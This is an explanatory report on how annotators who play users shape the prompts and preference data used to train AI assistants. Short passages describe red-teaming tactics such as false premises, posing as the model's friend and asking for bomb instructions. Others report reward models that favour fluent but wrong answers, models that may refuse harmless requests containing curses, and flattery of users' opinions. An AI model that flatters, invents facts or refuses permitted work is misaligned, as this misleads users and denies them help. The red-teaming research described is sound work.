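# How annotators playing users shape the dialogues collected for assistant training

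## What does an annotator do when playing the user?

In pretraining, the first stage of building an AI assistant such as ChatGPT or Claude, a language model learns to predict the next word from a very large body of text. The pretrained model can continue almost any passage, but it does not reliably answer questions or follow instructions, so developers train it further on conversations and on people's judgements of its answers. Some of those conversations come from real users, and others come from people paid by a developer to write to the model as a user might.

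An annotator is a person, usually paid, who writes messages to a model or judges its answers so that a developer can train on the resulting data. A dialogue in which an annotator writes the user's side is an annotator-authored dialogue. Each user message is a prompt, and a prompt and the model's reply make one turn.

### From pretrained model to assistant

Training after pretraining often starts with demonstrations, which pair a prompt with a good answer for the model to imitate. Annotators wrote both the prompts and the answers for Llama 2, a family of models that Meta released in 2023 (Touvron, Martin et al., *Llama 2*, 2023). The team stopped at 27,540 demonstrations and used no data from Meta's users. The model learned to produce only the answers, in situations supplied by the prompts. The researchers compared 180 human-written answers with the model's and found that the model's were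 often as good, so they moved most of the annotation effort to collecting preferences between answers.

A preference comparison records which of two or more answers an annotator judged better. Developers use many such records to train a reward model, a second model that gives any answer a numerical score. Touvron and colleagues trained theirs to minimise this quantity for each comparison:

Loss = −log σ( r(x, y_c) − r(x, y_r) )

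In this formula, x is the conversation up to and including the latest prompt, y_c is the answer the annotator chose, y_r is the rejected answer, and r is the reward model's score. The function σ converts the difference between the two scores into the probability that the reward model assigns to the annotator's choice. If the chosen answer scores 2 and the rejected one scores 1, that probability is about 0.73 and the loss is about 0.31. If the scores are reversed, the loss rises to about 1.31, and training moves the scores back towards the annotator's choice.

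In the reinforcement learning stage, the assistant answers a large number of prompts, the reward model rather than a person scores each answer, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Some developers now skip the separate reward model. *Decoding Alignment* (Chalkidis, 2025), a survey of what the developers of six model families have published about this training, notes a shift to Direct Preference Optimization, which trains the assistant directly on the comparisons. Both methods need someone to supply the prompts.

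### One session, message by message

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022), from Claude's developer Anthropic, is an early and detailed account of how annotators supply the user's messages. The researchers recruited people through the online labour platforms Mechanical Turk and Upwork and gave them a chat window. The project had no demonstration stage and started from a model that already behaved much as if sample dialogues with a helpful assistant preceded every conversation.

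The annotator types a message asking for help with any task that can be done through text, then sees two answers, from the same model or from two different ones. The annotator picks the more helpful and honest answer and rates how strongly they prefer it. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes an eight-point scale with no option for a tie. The chosen answer stays in the conversation, and the annotator replies to it. A conversation typically yielded about four comparisons. Bai and colleagues discarded those with the weakest preference rating and weighted the rest equally.

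Suppose an annotator plays someone moving house and asks how to get an upright piano to a third-floor flat without a lift. One answer recommends specialist movers and advises measuring the landings, while the other offers general packing tips. The annotator strongly prefers the first, and the conversation continues from that answer. The annotator then gives the width of the landing and asks whether the piano will go round the corner. One answer is just yes. The other explains why the piano's depth matters and asks for it, and the annotator moderately prefers this one. Finally, the annotator asks for a note to warn the neighbours. The two answers hardly differ, the annotator marks the weakest preference, and the developer discards the comparison. The three turns produce two usable records. In the second, x contains the first question, the advice about movers, and the message about the corner.

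An annotator playing the user may ask for help with a problem they don't have, such as moving a piano round a corner. Nobody then tries the advice, so the annotator has to judge it by how it reads. Bai and colleagues did not expect their annotators to do much fact-checking, and found that they often preferred answers with broken web links, which a user who needed the linked pages would have noticed.

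Annotators also used the same interface for red-teaming, in which people deliberately try to make a model produce harmful or wrong output. They picked the more harmful answer at each step, so the conversation grew worse as it went on, while conversations collected for helpfulness tended to improve. Bai and colleagues believed this difference made it harder to train one model to be both helpful and harmless, and they advised others to let red-teaming conversations continue from the better answer.

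Meta ran a similar loop on a much larger scale for Llama 2. The annotator wrote a prompt and received answers from two variants of the model, which the team sampled with different degrees of randomness to make the answers less alike. The annotator had to choose one and grade it as significantly better, better, slightly better, or negligibly better/unsure. In training, Touvron and colleagues required a wider gap between the two answers' scores when the preference was stronger. They collected helpfulness and safety data under separate guidelines, and for safety the annotators also recorded whether each answer was safe. New batches arrived weekly, for a total of 1,418,091 comparisons from dialogues that averaged 3.9 turns.

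Touvron and colleagues chose two-way comparison mainly because it let them maximise the diversity of the prompts they collected. They do not explain how it does this, but quick comparisons plausibly leave annotators more time to write new prompts.

### Author and judge

An annotator playing the user writes the user's messages and chooses the best of the model's answers. The annotator also decides what the answers are about, how much background the model gets, and when the conversation ends. The developer's written instructions, or brief, and the way annotators are paid both narrow these choices.

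A developer can fix poor judging by giving the same pairs of answers to better judges, but re-judging can't add situations that annotators never acted out. If no annotator pastes in a broken spreadsheet formula and asks for help under time pressure, the reward model's scores for that situation will depend on what it learned from other conversations.

Bai and colleagues guessed that annotators who wrote well and drew the model into interesting discussions would also judge its answers well. They therefore vetted their most prolific annotators by reading samples of their dialogues, and did not filter anyone by how accurately they chose between answers. They later found that Anthropic's researchers agreed with the annotators only about 63% of the time, when chance would give 50%. This doesn't settle whether the annotators judged badly, since the researchers aren't a neutral standard either, but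 it gives little support to the original guess.

Lambert reports a question inspired by John Schulman, one of OpenAI's founders, about whether the person who writes a prompt should also judge the answers. One reason to split the roles is that a person who has put an opinion into the prompt may favour the answer that agrees with it, and a reward model trained on such choices would encourage flattery. But a live conversation cannot continue until somebody has picked an answer, so a separate judge would have to wait at every turn. Projects that collect long conversations therefore tend to give both jobs to the same person.

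### The collected prompts and the deployed ones

A prompt distribution is how often each kind of request occurs in a set of conversations. For a situation x, p(x) is its share of what annotators wrote in the collected data, and q(x) is its share of what users write to the assistant after release. Because x includes the earlier turns, p and q cover later messages in a conversation as well as the first.

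Training the reward model minimises the average loss over p:

L = −E_{x∼p} [ log σ( r(x, y_c) − r(x, y_r) ) ]

The sign E_{x∼p} means "the average over situations drawn in the proportions p". Users, however, experience the average over q. A difference between the two is a distribution shift. Some invented figures, with only two kinds of request in the world, show what it can do:

| Kind of request | Share under p | Share under q | How often the reward model picks the better answer |
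|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 90% | 40% | 75% |
| Repairing code | 10% | 60% | 55% |

The reward model is right 73% of the time averaged over p and 63% averaged over q. A developer who tests on held-back annotator data will measure the 73%. Touvron and colleagues built their main test sets this way, setting aside 1,000 examples from each batch, and Bai and colleagues also held back part of their collection.

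Bai and colleagues found that their reward model's scores predicted quite accurately how often annotators would prefer one answer to another. They expected the scores to do the same for people who would later use the assistant, "if they are well-represented by our crowdworker distribution". This assumption covers both of the annotators' jobs, asking questions and judging answers, since users might ask different questions as well as want different things from an answer.

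The phrase "on-distribution" can mislead in this literature because it often refers to the assistant's answers, not the users' requests. As Llama 2 improved, its answers changed, and a reward model trained on older answers would have begun to misjudge the new ones. Touvron and colleagues therefore collected comparisons from the latest version before each new round of training. Bai and colleagues tested reward models trained only on machine-written answers with a pair that researchers had written by hand. The models strongly preferred a fluent but subtly wrong account of American presidential elections to an honest admission of ignorance. Collecting new comparisons every week protects against this kind of gap, but it doesn't bring the annotators' requests closer to those of real users if the same people keep inventing the same sorts of request.

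Developers can observe q in their own traffic. Outside researchers mostly lack access to that traffic, so they rely on public collections of real conversations such as WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M.

### Where prompts come from

Annotators who write live, as in the Anthropic and Meta projects, react to what the model has just produced. *A Longitudinal Study on Different Annotator Feedback Loops in Complex RAG Tasks* (2025) describes a more recent example, in which an internal team and 40 external annotators created multi-turn conversations over about a year for systems that look up documents before answering.

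Annotators can also write single prompts outside any conversation. Meta's demonstrations were largely of this kind, and so was part of the data for InstructGPT, the 2022 OpenAI model that preceded ChatGPT. According to Chalkidis, OpenAI's preference data covered about 10,000 prompts from hired annotators and about 41,000 from customers who had used its models through a programming interface or a test page. For the customers' prompts, a customer wrote the request and an annotator, who had never needed the answer, ranked four to nine replies to it.

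Customers' prompts like these come from real-user logs, which record conversations that people began for their own purposes. The InstructGPT team removed duplicates and personal information from its log and capped the number of prompts per customer, so even this portion of p was not an exact copy of q. Logs can also supply judgements. Lambert describes how ChatGPT has shown ordinary users two answers and asked them to choose, though he adds that a developer may use such choices only to evaluate models, not to train them.

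The Open Assistant project of 2023 relied on unpaid volunteers to write both sides of its dialogues. These volunteers had no employer to satisfy, but like paid annotators, they were often writing in order to produce data.

Finally, a language model can write the user's side, acting as a user simulator. Unlike a model that only rewrites existing prompts, a simulator has to carry on a conversation and respond to answers it did not choose in advance. According to Chalkidis, the developers of Qwen 2, a model family from the Chinese company Alibaba, used the rewriting approach. They tagged a large set of instructions by topic and complexity, selected a representative sample, and had it automatically expanded into harder variants.

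### What developers have disclosed since 2025

Little is known about how much of each source goes into current assistants. Chalkidis calls the selection of prompts "under-documented" and finds that the fullest accounts date from 2022 and 2023. In the documents released with Claude 4 and GPT-5 in 2025, the developers do not explain how they used human-collected data, if they used any. In its Llama 4 documentation from the same year, Meta mentions human-generated data from vendors alongside synthetic data in connection with safety, but gives no breakdown.

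Article 53(1)(d) of the EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content. *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) examines this requirement. The European Commission's *General FAQ* lists the kinds of source that the official template covers, including public datasets, private datasets, scraped pages, user data and synthetic data. The list has no separate entry for dialogue written by annotators.

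In its *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic reports using "prompts and preference data used during reinforcement learning" but does not state who wrote the prompts. It says it may train on chats and coding sessions that users have allowed it to use or have sent in as feedback, and on its employees' use of unreleased models. It also reports using synthetic data from language models, but does not specify whether any of those models played a user. It mentions neither annotators nor volunteers. In *Claude Opus 5* (2026), the AI Accountability Lab in Dublin gave the summary a C for transparency and a D+ for usefulness, partly because Anthropic did not list the services from which it collects user data.

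Other Anthropic documents show that the company still uses annotators. The system card for Claude Opus 4.8, as excerpted by the policy-tracking website ConductAtlas, mentions workers hired through data platforms for preference selection, safety evaluation and adversarial testing. Adversarial testing normally requires someone to write the user's side of the dialogue. It is unclear whether workers also do this for preference selection, because Anthropic's notice on model training describes reviewers who compare several responses to "a given prompt" but doesn't say who wrote the prompt. The company's privacy policy, also excerpted by ConductAtlas, lists data from "our users or crowd workers" as a single item.

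OpenAI's wording for GPT-5 is just as broad, since the passage quoted in Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* (2025) groups users with human trainers and researchers. Maynard, who tracked down published EU summaries for a blog, found that OpenAI and Meta answered yes to the question about training on user data, while the makers of three open models, Apertus, Bielik and SmolLM3, answered no. Maynard points out that nobody outside the companies checks these answers.

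Lambert writes that, as of 2026, no open model has been released with both its full human preference data and an account of how the developer collected it. He also writes that, apart from preference comparisons, developers now pay people mainly to work on difficult tasks and to write prompts, which determine the topics a model trains on.

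## What do annotators ask, and how far does the brief decide it?

Before annotators write their first message, the developer has usually told them what sort of task to set and shown them some examples, and may also have given them a list of subjects or a quota. The prompts therefore reflect both the annotators' own ideas and the developer's instructions. If a dataset has many cooking questions, the annotators may have liked cooking, or the brief may have used a recipe as an example.

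Suppose a developer issues several different instructions and collects a share w_b of all conversations under instruction b. The prompt distribution is then

p(x) = Σ_b w_b · p(x | b)

where p(x | b) is how often situation x comes up among annotators who received instruction b. The developer sets the shares w_b through quotas and task assignments, and influences p(x | b) through the wording of each instruction. The annotators supply the rest.

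### Three kinds of prompt for InstructGPT

GPT-3, OpenAI's earlier model, continued whatever text it received, so customers tended to write openings for it to complete. A customer who wanted names for a baby might start a numbered list and leave the third line blank. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) explain in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* that customers seldom sent GPT-3 plain instructions. OpenAI needed instructions to train InstructGPT, its first model that would follow them, so its brief asked contractors to write three kinds of prompts.

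For a plain prompt, annotators made up any task, provided that the tasks as a whole were diverse. For a few-shot prompt, which includes worked examples, they wrote an instruction and several queries with the correct response to each. For a user-based prompt, they wrote prompts to match the plans that people on the waiting list for OpenAI's programming interface had described in their applications.

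To protect the applicants' privacy, another worker first turned the applications into vague, general tasks. Suppose a garden centre had applied because it wanted to answer emails about dying plants. The annotator might have seen only "reply to customer emails". The prompt's purpose would still have come from a real applicant, but the annotator would have had to invent the customer, the complaint and the shop.

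Ouyang and colleagues do not report how many prompts of each kind they collected, so nobody can work out the shares w_b for this brief. They do report who wrote the prompts at each stage of training:

| Training stage | Prompts from annotators | Prompts from customers | Annotators' share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations | 11,295 | 1,430 | 89% |
| Reward model | 6,623 | 26,584 | 20% |
| Reinforcement learning | 0 | 31,144 | 0% |

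Chalkidis's higher totals for the preference data include prompts that OpenAI held back for validation.

Annotators wrote most of the prompts for the stage in which the model learned to follow instructions, and most later prompts came from customers. But the customers were writing to an early InstructGPT model trained on demonstrations, and they probably sent it more of the requests it handled well. If so, the annotators' early prompts also had some influence on what the customers asked.

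Annotators may have avoided sensitive subjects when they made up tasks themselves. Contractors labeled 0.9% of the demonstration prompts as sensitive, most of which annotators wrote, compared with 6.9% of the reward model prompts, most of which customers wrote. The evidence is weak because OpenAI changed its labels during the project and did not apply every label to every prompt, and the published percentages do not separate annotators' prompts from customers'.

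### Why the annotators' prompts were longer

One might expect people who are paid to invent requests to keep them brief. In the InstructGPT demonstrations, the annotators' prompts were nearly three times as long as the customers' on average. The lengths below are in tokens, the words and pieces of words that a language model processes:

| | Annotators' prompts | Customers' prompts |
|---|---|---|
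| Mean length of prompt | 437 | 153 |
| Median length of prompt | 324 | 67 |
| Mean length of written answer | 38 | 88 |
| Median length of written answer | 18 | 39 |

The few-shot brief can produce this pattern by itself. Ouyang and colleagues give the example of an instruction to state the sentiment of a tweet, with tweets as the queries and "Positive" or "Negative" as the responses. If an annotator supplies six labelled tweets, OpenAI could remove the label from one and place the instruction and the other five labelled tweets in front of it, making a long prompt with a one-word answer. Repeating this for each tweet would make six training examples from one idea.

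In general, if the instruction has m tokens and the annotator supplies K queries of t tokens each, with responses of a tokens, then

length of prompt = m + K·t + (K − 1)·a

and the answer has only a tokens. With an instruction of 10 tokens, six tweets of 40 tokens and one-token labels, the prompt has 255 tokens and the answer has one. An annotator who had asked about a single tweet would have written a prompt of 50 tokens.

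The same team of contractors answered both sets of prompts, so differences in how much they liked to write cannot easily explain why the answers to annotators' prompts were shorter. The tasks must have called for shorter answers. Ouyang and colleagues do not give separate lengths for plain, few-shot and user-based prompts, so we don't know exactly how much the template contributed. They do say that annotator prompts far outnumbered customer prompts at this stage because they used the template to build several examples from each instruction, which means the 11,295 annotator prompts contain a smaller number of separate ideas.

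Annotators who chatted live with Meta's models for Llama 3, a later model family released in 2024, wrote much shorter prompts, averaging about 45 tokens overall and about 36 in general English. The two companies count tokens differently, but that could not account for a tenfold difference. Annotators can write either long or short prompts, and the form of the task strongly affects which they produce.

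The template may also have affected the mix of tasks. Classification, as in the tweet example, made up only 3.5% of customers' prompts in the reward-model data, while requests to generate new text made up 45.6%. If many few-shot prompts resembled the tweet example, the demonstrations contained far more classification than customers asked for. This is a guess, because Ouyang and colleagues publish no comparable breakdown for the annotators' prompts.

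### Anthropic's instructions and a Slack message

Anthropic gave its annotators more freedom. Bai and colleagues explain that they could ask for help with a task or discuss any topic that interested them. Annotators saw the basic instructions when they first opened the chat window and could refer to them throughout. The researchers also largely let them decide what "helpful" meant.

A linked page gave longer instructions, mostly about judging answers. The researchers warned annotators that the model invented facts, websites and statistics, and told them not to reward this. They illustrated the point with two sample requests, one asking what flights from Dallas to Atlanta would cost and the other asking how to introduce a new dog to the family cat. Both are short, practical questions with no attached material. The researchers chose them to illustrate good and bad answers, but an annotator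 short of ideas could easily have taken them as models for a good question.

Bai and colleagues also generally discouraged repetition, and looked for variety when they vetted annotators' dialogues. They suspected that people who had done the task many times might have moved on to more esoteric conversations. Real users have no reason to avoid a request that they or someone else has already made. Discouraging repetition helps a developer collect a wider range of requests, but it also makes common requests rarer in the data than they are in real use.

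Partway through the project, the researchers sent a Slack message to their select annotators, a group of about 30 who regularly received high-priority work. The message contained suggestions for more advanced conversations, which the researchers described as "just ideas". Six of them concerned helpfulness:

| What the researchers suggested | What it would add to the data |
|---|---|
| Paste in some text and ask for a new style or format, such as a summary in exactly two bullet points | Prompts with source material, and comparisons that depend on whether an answer obeyed a checkable instruction |
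| Ask "Who are you?" or "Do you have a family?" and encourage the model to admit that it is an AI | Comparisons about how the model describes itself |
| Paste in a long document and ask questions about it, or ask for quotations or a summary of specific information | Long prompts, with answers that the annotator can check against the text |
| Ask for a very concise or a very thorough answer, and reward the model for complying | Examples in which the best length depends on the request |
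| Have the model write something in stages, or ask for specific edits | Later turns that depend on earlier ones, in conversations that stay with one piece of work |
| Ask for help with a task that only looks bad, such as making an angry, curse-filled email friendly | Harmless requests that contain offensive language |

Most of the second column is inferred from the suggestions, but Bai and colleagues said the angry email was meant to distinguish helpfulness from harmlessness more precisely. If a reward model encountered curse words only in red-teaming conversations, it might learn to favour a refusal whenever they appeared. A few requests to clean up a rude email would give it examples where the helpful answer deserved the higher score.

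Several suggestions probably brought the data closer to real use. OpenAI's customers also pasted in text for the model to rewrite or summarise, and these two categories made up about 11% of their prompts in the InstructGPT reward-model data. An annotator with no report to revise or meeting to prepare for may not think of pasting in a document unless someone suggests it. Real users also ask "Who are you?", but the researchers suggested that question so that annotators could reward the answer the researchers had already chosen.

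For red-teaming, the researchers suggested claiming that the model had given useful advice on robbing a bank the day before, or asking how it had become so good at sword fighting. They also proposed nonsense questions, such as why it is important to add machine screws when cooking pasta, hoping the model would learn to contradict the user. People do ask less absurd questions based on false assumptions, and an obvious case makes it easy to see when a model fails to object.

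A message to 30 people could have had a large effect on this dataset, because roughly 20 annotators had produced about 80% of the data when Bai and colleagues first assessed them. The researchers did not compare the prompts written before and after the message, so the size of its effect is unknown.

### Briefs that follow the model's weaknesses

A developer may also revise the brief as the model improves. Meta trained Llama 3 in six rounds, collecting new preference comparisons each time. It reviewed the results, gave annotators feedback, and asked for more complex prompts in areas where the model was still weak. Prompts and answers were longer on average than for Llama 2, which Meta's researchers took as a sign that the tasks had become more complex.

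Once a model handles simple requests well, its two answers to a simple question will usually both be fine, so comparing them adds little to the reward model's training. Meta discarded comparisons in which the annotator found the answers similar, so easy prompts would have wasted much of the annotators' time.

The distribution of prompts therefore shifts as the model improves. Users still ask for simple recipes after the assistant has become good at them. But if annotators write harder prompts after every round, easy requests will make up a shrinking share of the new data, even if their share of real use stays constant.

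Complexity is also hard to specify in a brief. One measure Meta used to select training examples was the number of separate intentions in a prompt. An annotator can make a prompt harder by adding conditions, such as that a wedding speech have four paragraphs, mention three cities and avoid the letter z. A user's wedding speech is more likely to be hard because the bride's parents are divorced and will both be in the room. The two prompts may be equally hard, but they require different abilities.

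Google's contractors appear to have worked from similar lists of weaknesses. According to TechRepublic's *Scale AI Leaks Meta, Google, xAI Confidential Files*, Business Insider reviewed 85 documents that Scale AI, which supplies annotators to AI developers, had left open to anyone with the link. At least seven were manuals for work on Bard, then Google's chatbot. They described specific faults, such as Bard's difficulty with complex questions, and included instructions for addressing them.

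The same files covered at least ten projects for xAI, the developer of the chatbot Grok. One of them, Project Xylophone, included 700 wide-ranging prompts meant to improve Grok's conversation. If annotators opened their conversations with these prompts, they chose only the follow-up messages themselves.

### Topics that developers supplied or barred

Some briefs reflect what a developer wants its assistant to say on particular subjects. BusinessGhana's *Inside Grok's war on woke* carries a Business Insider investigation based on internal documents and interviews with seven current and former xAI employees. It lists sample prompts from Grok's training, including whether it was acceptable to misgender Caitlyn Jenner to prevent a nuclear apocalypse and whether it was possible to be racist against white people. xAI told its annotators, whom it calls tutors, to look out for "woke ideology" and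 "cancel culture". The employees described this work as part of Elon Musk's plan to offer an alternative to chatbots he considered "woke".

Some users do ask a chatbot such questions to test its politics. But the share of these prompts in the training data would depend on how much xAI cared about the answers, so it wouldn't show what Grok's users, or even its tutors, wanted to discuss.

In another xAI project, the suggested topics had nothing to do with a need for information. *xAI workers balked over training request to help "give Grok a face"* describes Skippy, for which employees supplied recordings to teach Grok to interpret facial expressions. xAI advised them to avoid one-word answers, always ask follow-up questions and maintain eye contact. It also suggested provocative subjects, including how they secretly manipulated people to get their way. Skippy is an unusually clear case of a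 developer specifying both the subject and how to keep a conversation going, though the recordings were not ordinary text data for an assistant. The number of follow-up questions in them would mostly measure compliance with the instructions rather than curiosity.

Developers also rule subjects out. A blog, Mr Branding (2025), describes a Meta voice project in which testers made recordings in playful or emotional tones and could ask the model to speak like a wizard or an excited student. Meta reportedly barred sex, politics, violence and real people. The account is second-hand and gives no documents, so it is much weaker evidence than the reports based on leaked files. Under such a ban, p(x) is zero for any barred situation x. A developer who knows that politics is rare in its data can give the few political examples more weight in training, but can't do this if there are none.

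Many of the documents that have reached the press deal with the assistant's answers rather than the annotators' questions. Futurism reports that the magazine Inc. obtained the safety guidelines of Surge AI, another supplier of annotators. The guidelines, last updated in July 2024, cover medical advice, sexually explicit content, hate speech and violence. Surge's contractors work through its subsidiary DataAnnotation.Tech on models including Anthropic's Claude. Willison (2025) notes on his blog that Meta's internal content standards, which Reuters obtained, run to more than 200 pages and define the chatbot behaviour that staff and contractors should treat as acceptable.

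Rules for how a model should answer can still affect what annotators ask. An annotator who has to judge whether a model follows the rules on medical advice needs a conversation where someone asks for it, and may write a question close to the line between acceptable and unacceptable answers. People who are just worried about a rash don't think about that line when they ask.

These leaks are a poor basis for estimating how often any subject appears in training data. Reporters quote the strangest prompts, so a question about a nuclear apocalypse gets the opening paragraph while a list of 700 prompts about everyday matters gets a sentence. The leaks show that developers supply topics, but not what the same annotators would have asked without them.

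### The same people under three briefs

PRISM, a collection of 8,011 conversations between people and 21 language models, comes closest to an experiment on that question. Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024), in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, recruited 1,500 participants, paid them £9 an hour, and asked each to hold six conversations, two under each of three instructions. In unguided conversations, participants could talk about anything. In values-guided conversations, they were asked to raise something important to them or representative of their values, such as work, religion, family and relationships, politics or culture. In controversy-guided conversations, they were asked to choose a topic on which people in their community, culture or country would disagree.

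To find out what people talked about, Kirk and colleagues converted each opening prompt into numbers that represent its meaning and used a program to group similar prompts. About 70% of the prompts fell into 22 topics, and the rest fitted none. They then estimated how the probability of choosing each topic varied with the instruction and with the participant's gender, age, region of birth, ethnicity and religion.

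The one-sentence instruction changed what the same participants talked about, with statistically significant differences for all of the 22 topics except climate change. Unguided conversations were associated with popular culture, recipes and travel recommendations. Values guidance was associated with managing relationships, searching for a job, and religion and spirituality. Under controversy guidance, participants were more likely to discuss gender and LGBTQ+ identity, the Israel–Palestine conflict or abortion.

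PRISM also shows how a quota can determine the overall mix of topics. The researchers assigned a third of the conversations to each of three instructions. Suppose, with invented figures, that abortion came up in 1% of unguided conversations, 2% of values-guided ones and 12% of controversy-guided ones. It would then come up in 5% of all conversations. If the researchers had instead assigned 80% of the conversations to the unguided instruction and 10% to each of the others, the figure would have been 2.2%, without any change in how participants responded to each instruction.

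The change of subject also affected how participants judged the models. Zephyr-7b, a small open model, ranked highly in controversy-guided conversations but not in unguided ones, while Anthropic's Claude 2 showed the opposite pattern. A developer using such ratings to choose between models could therefore choose differently under a different brief.

Even the unguided conversations are an imperfect record of what participants would have asked unprompted. Before chatting, each person had completed a survey describing their values and writing instructions for an ideal AI. They also knew they had to hold conversations about values and controversies, and may have saved their weightier subjects for those. This would have made the unguided conversations more trivial and exaggerated the effect of the brief. Participants also chose which type of conversation to begin each time, so the order was not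 random. Because everyone was in a paid study, PRISM compares one brief with another rather than a brief with ordinary use.

Participants' backgrounds were less consistently related to their topics. After Kirk and colleagues accounted for the instruction, 11% of the estimated differences between groups were significant at the 1% level, where chance alone would produce about 1%. Women and non-binary people discussed gender and LGBTQ+ issues more than men did, and older people discussed elections and travel more than younger people. Black participants raised climate change less often than White participants. But people from different backgrounds also asked many of the same things. Among small clusters of very similar prompts, 84% were at least as demographically mixed as expected from random sampling. One cluster of prompts asking whether God exists included seven religious participants and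 seven non-religious ones.

The figures of 21 topics out of 22 and 11% of group differences count statistically significant results and do not measure the size of the effects, so they don't show that the brief matters several times as much as the person. Every participant contributed to all three instructions, which makes even a modest effect of the instructions easy to detect, whereas some demographic groups were small, which makes differences between them harder to detect.

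The effect of an instruction's wording also depends on the background of the person who receives it. Participants from the United States asked about abortion more often than those from any other region, though all had received the same invitation to raise something that divided their own community.

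## Whose needs and voices do annotators bring?

Two annotators with the same brief can write almost the same prompt for different reasons. One asks how to get a deposit back because her landlord has kept hers, while the other just needs something to ask. The opening message doesn't show this difference, but it matters more once the model replies with a question, because only the first annotator has a real lease to check for the answer.

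### Three ways to play the user

Annotators can ask as themselves, invent a user, or act out an assigned persona, which is an identity, situation and manner supplied by the developer. In Anthropic's longer instructions to annotators, Bai and colleagues noted that an annotator might tell the model about a difficult personal situation, and that a good answer might then need to show empathy. That description would fit either a real situation or an invented one.

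Suppose an annotator asks the model for help with a real problem she has with her landlord. If she has to tell the model what her lease says about cleaning, she can look it up. She plans to send the letter the model drafts, so she has a reason to check that it cites the right country's law. But the company that pays her will keep the conversation, so she may leave out that her dog ruined the carpet.

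An annotator who invents a tenant also has to invent the lease. She can give it whatever clause makes the next message easiest to write, and she can accept any letter that sounds firm. She may still borrow details from a friend's dispute, so an invented user can contain some real experience.

A developer might ask an annotator to play an anxious student from abroad. This could add a kind of user missing from the workforce. But she has only the assignment and her own idea of such a student to work from, so she may just add a few exclamation marks to show anxiety.

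The table lists what each approach is likely to keep or lose, based on reasoning about the nature of the task rather than measurements.

| | Asking as themselves | Inventing a user | Acting an assigned persona |
|---|---|---|---|
| Need | Real, if they would have asked anyway | Imagined | Chosen by the developer |
| Missing context | They know it or can look it up | They make it up when asked | They have what the assignment states and make up the rest |
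| Stake in the answer | They may act on it | None beyond the job | None beyond the job |
| Emotion | Felt, though perhaps held back | Performed | Performed to order |
| Private facts | True, but easy to withhold | Fictional | Fictional |
| Impatience | With a bad answer, or with the job | Mostly with the job | Mostly with the job |

Eskenazi, Mehri and colleagues (2019), in *Beyond Turing*, define real users as people with a personal need for what a system offers, whether that is help with a task, enjoyment or companionship. A paid worker who later returns unprompted because the system was useful also counts. By this definition, the same person can be a real user at one time and an annotator at another, and an annotator who brings a problem of their own to work falls somewhere between the two.

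### Playing a friend or an attacker

Red-teaming depends more openly on pretence. In a Slack message to their select annotators, Bai and colleagues suggested, among other things, addressing the model as a human and a real-life friend with a backstory. An annotator might reminisce about a camping trip and ask whether the model's knee had healed. The researchers wanted the model to correct the misunderstanding instead of playing along.

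Some users talk to an assistant as a friend, but those who want company may know that it has no body. When an annotator pretends to be the assistant's friend, the dialogue tests whether the model will claim a shared past. It provides much less information about what to say to a lonely user, because the annotator is trying to trick the model and doesn't need comfort.

An annotator can also play someone whose knowledge they lack. *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022) describes Anthropic's red-teaming project, in which some annotators asked for instructions for making bombs or illegal drugs. The researchers weren't sure that these annotators knew enough to judge how harmful the answers were. They also saw no attacks that asked for malicious code, although the models had been trained partly on code, and thought a team with more domain experts might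 have tried this.

It is unclear how often developers assign annotators full personas in current contractor projects. Annotators writing the user-based prompts for InstructGPT received a purpose, which is part of a persona, but no description of the person they were writing as.

### Assigned and genuine requests for a bus

The closest comparison of assigned and genuine requests long predates today's assistants. *Comparing Spoken Dialog Corpora Collected with Recruited Subjects versus Real Users* (Ai, Raux and colleagues, 2007) examined calls to Let's Go, an automated telephone system that answered questions about Pittsburgh buses when the transport authority's operators were off duty. The researchers recruited 39 people from the University of Pittsburgh and asked each to plan three trips by phone. They used maps and pictures to show each trip's starting point, destination and time limit,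 so as not to influence the callers' wording, then compared 102 of the resulting calls with 200 from the public.

| | Recruited callers | Real callers |
|---|---|---|
| Turns per call and words per turn | More | Fewer |
| Interruptions, requests for help and use of the keypad | Fewer | More |
| Common way to begin | A departure place | A bus route number |
| Calls the system completed | 80.7% | 67% |

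The callers' opening words show how an assignment can remove context. Someone who takes the same bus every day can ask for it by number. The recruits' assignments gave places and times but no route, so even a very good actor would have had less reason to start with a route number.

The system completed about four in five calls from the recruits and two in three from the public. A call counted as complete if the system gathered enough information to search its database and reported a result, even if the result was that the system didn't cover the route. Ai and colleagues suggest that the recruits were more patient and tried harder to finish. A developer who tested the system only on recruits would have overestimated how often it completed calls for the public.

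The recruits also called from a quiet laboratory on a landline, after two minutes of practice, whereas a real caller might have been standing in the street. The experiment therefore can't isolate the effect of needing a bus. The researchers found no significant difference in how often callers supplied trip details, or in how often the system asked for or confirmed information. Recruited callers can apparently reproduce much of a dialogue's structure while behaving differently when something goes wrong.

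There seems to be no published study of today's assistants in which the same people bring their own problems on one occasion and act out matched assignments on another. Web search offers a partial parallel. Russell and Grimes, in *Assigned tasks are not the same as self-chosen Web search tasks*, found that people spent longer on their own tasks than on assigned ones but made fewer queries, and of different kinds. The number of messages may therefore be a poor measure of how much somebody cares about an answer.

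### Are paid users less persistent?

Eskenazi and colleagues argue that paid users have no incentive to get the right answer. They say these users accept mistakes, add no context to help the system, and abandon their original goal if reaching it would take a longer conversation. In their example, a caller asks for Eritrean food and the system checks whether any kind of food will do. The paid user says yes, while the real user objects, repeats the request, and explains that Eritrean food is like Ethiopian or Somali food. The two dialogues are identical until the last message, so they probably illustrate the argument rather than record two actual callers.

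*Interactive Evaluation of Dialog Track at DSTC9* (2022) gives a similar reason for preferring real users. The organisers of this research competition for dialogue systems recruited unpaid visitors through Facebook advertisements and expected people who cared about the outcome to have longer, more meaningful conversations.

But paid users had the longer conversations in two datasets. The recruits who called Let's Go took more turns than the public did. *User Response and Sentiment Prediction for Automatic Dialogue Evaluation* (2021) reports an average of 14.5 turns for 87 conversations between paid users and a spoken chatbot, compared with 11.7 turns for 687 conversations with real users. The paid testers of the Amazon Alexa chatbot in *What is wrong with you?* (2022) were internal workers whose job was to probe the system, and the paper describes them as much more proactive than real users.

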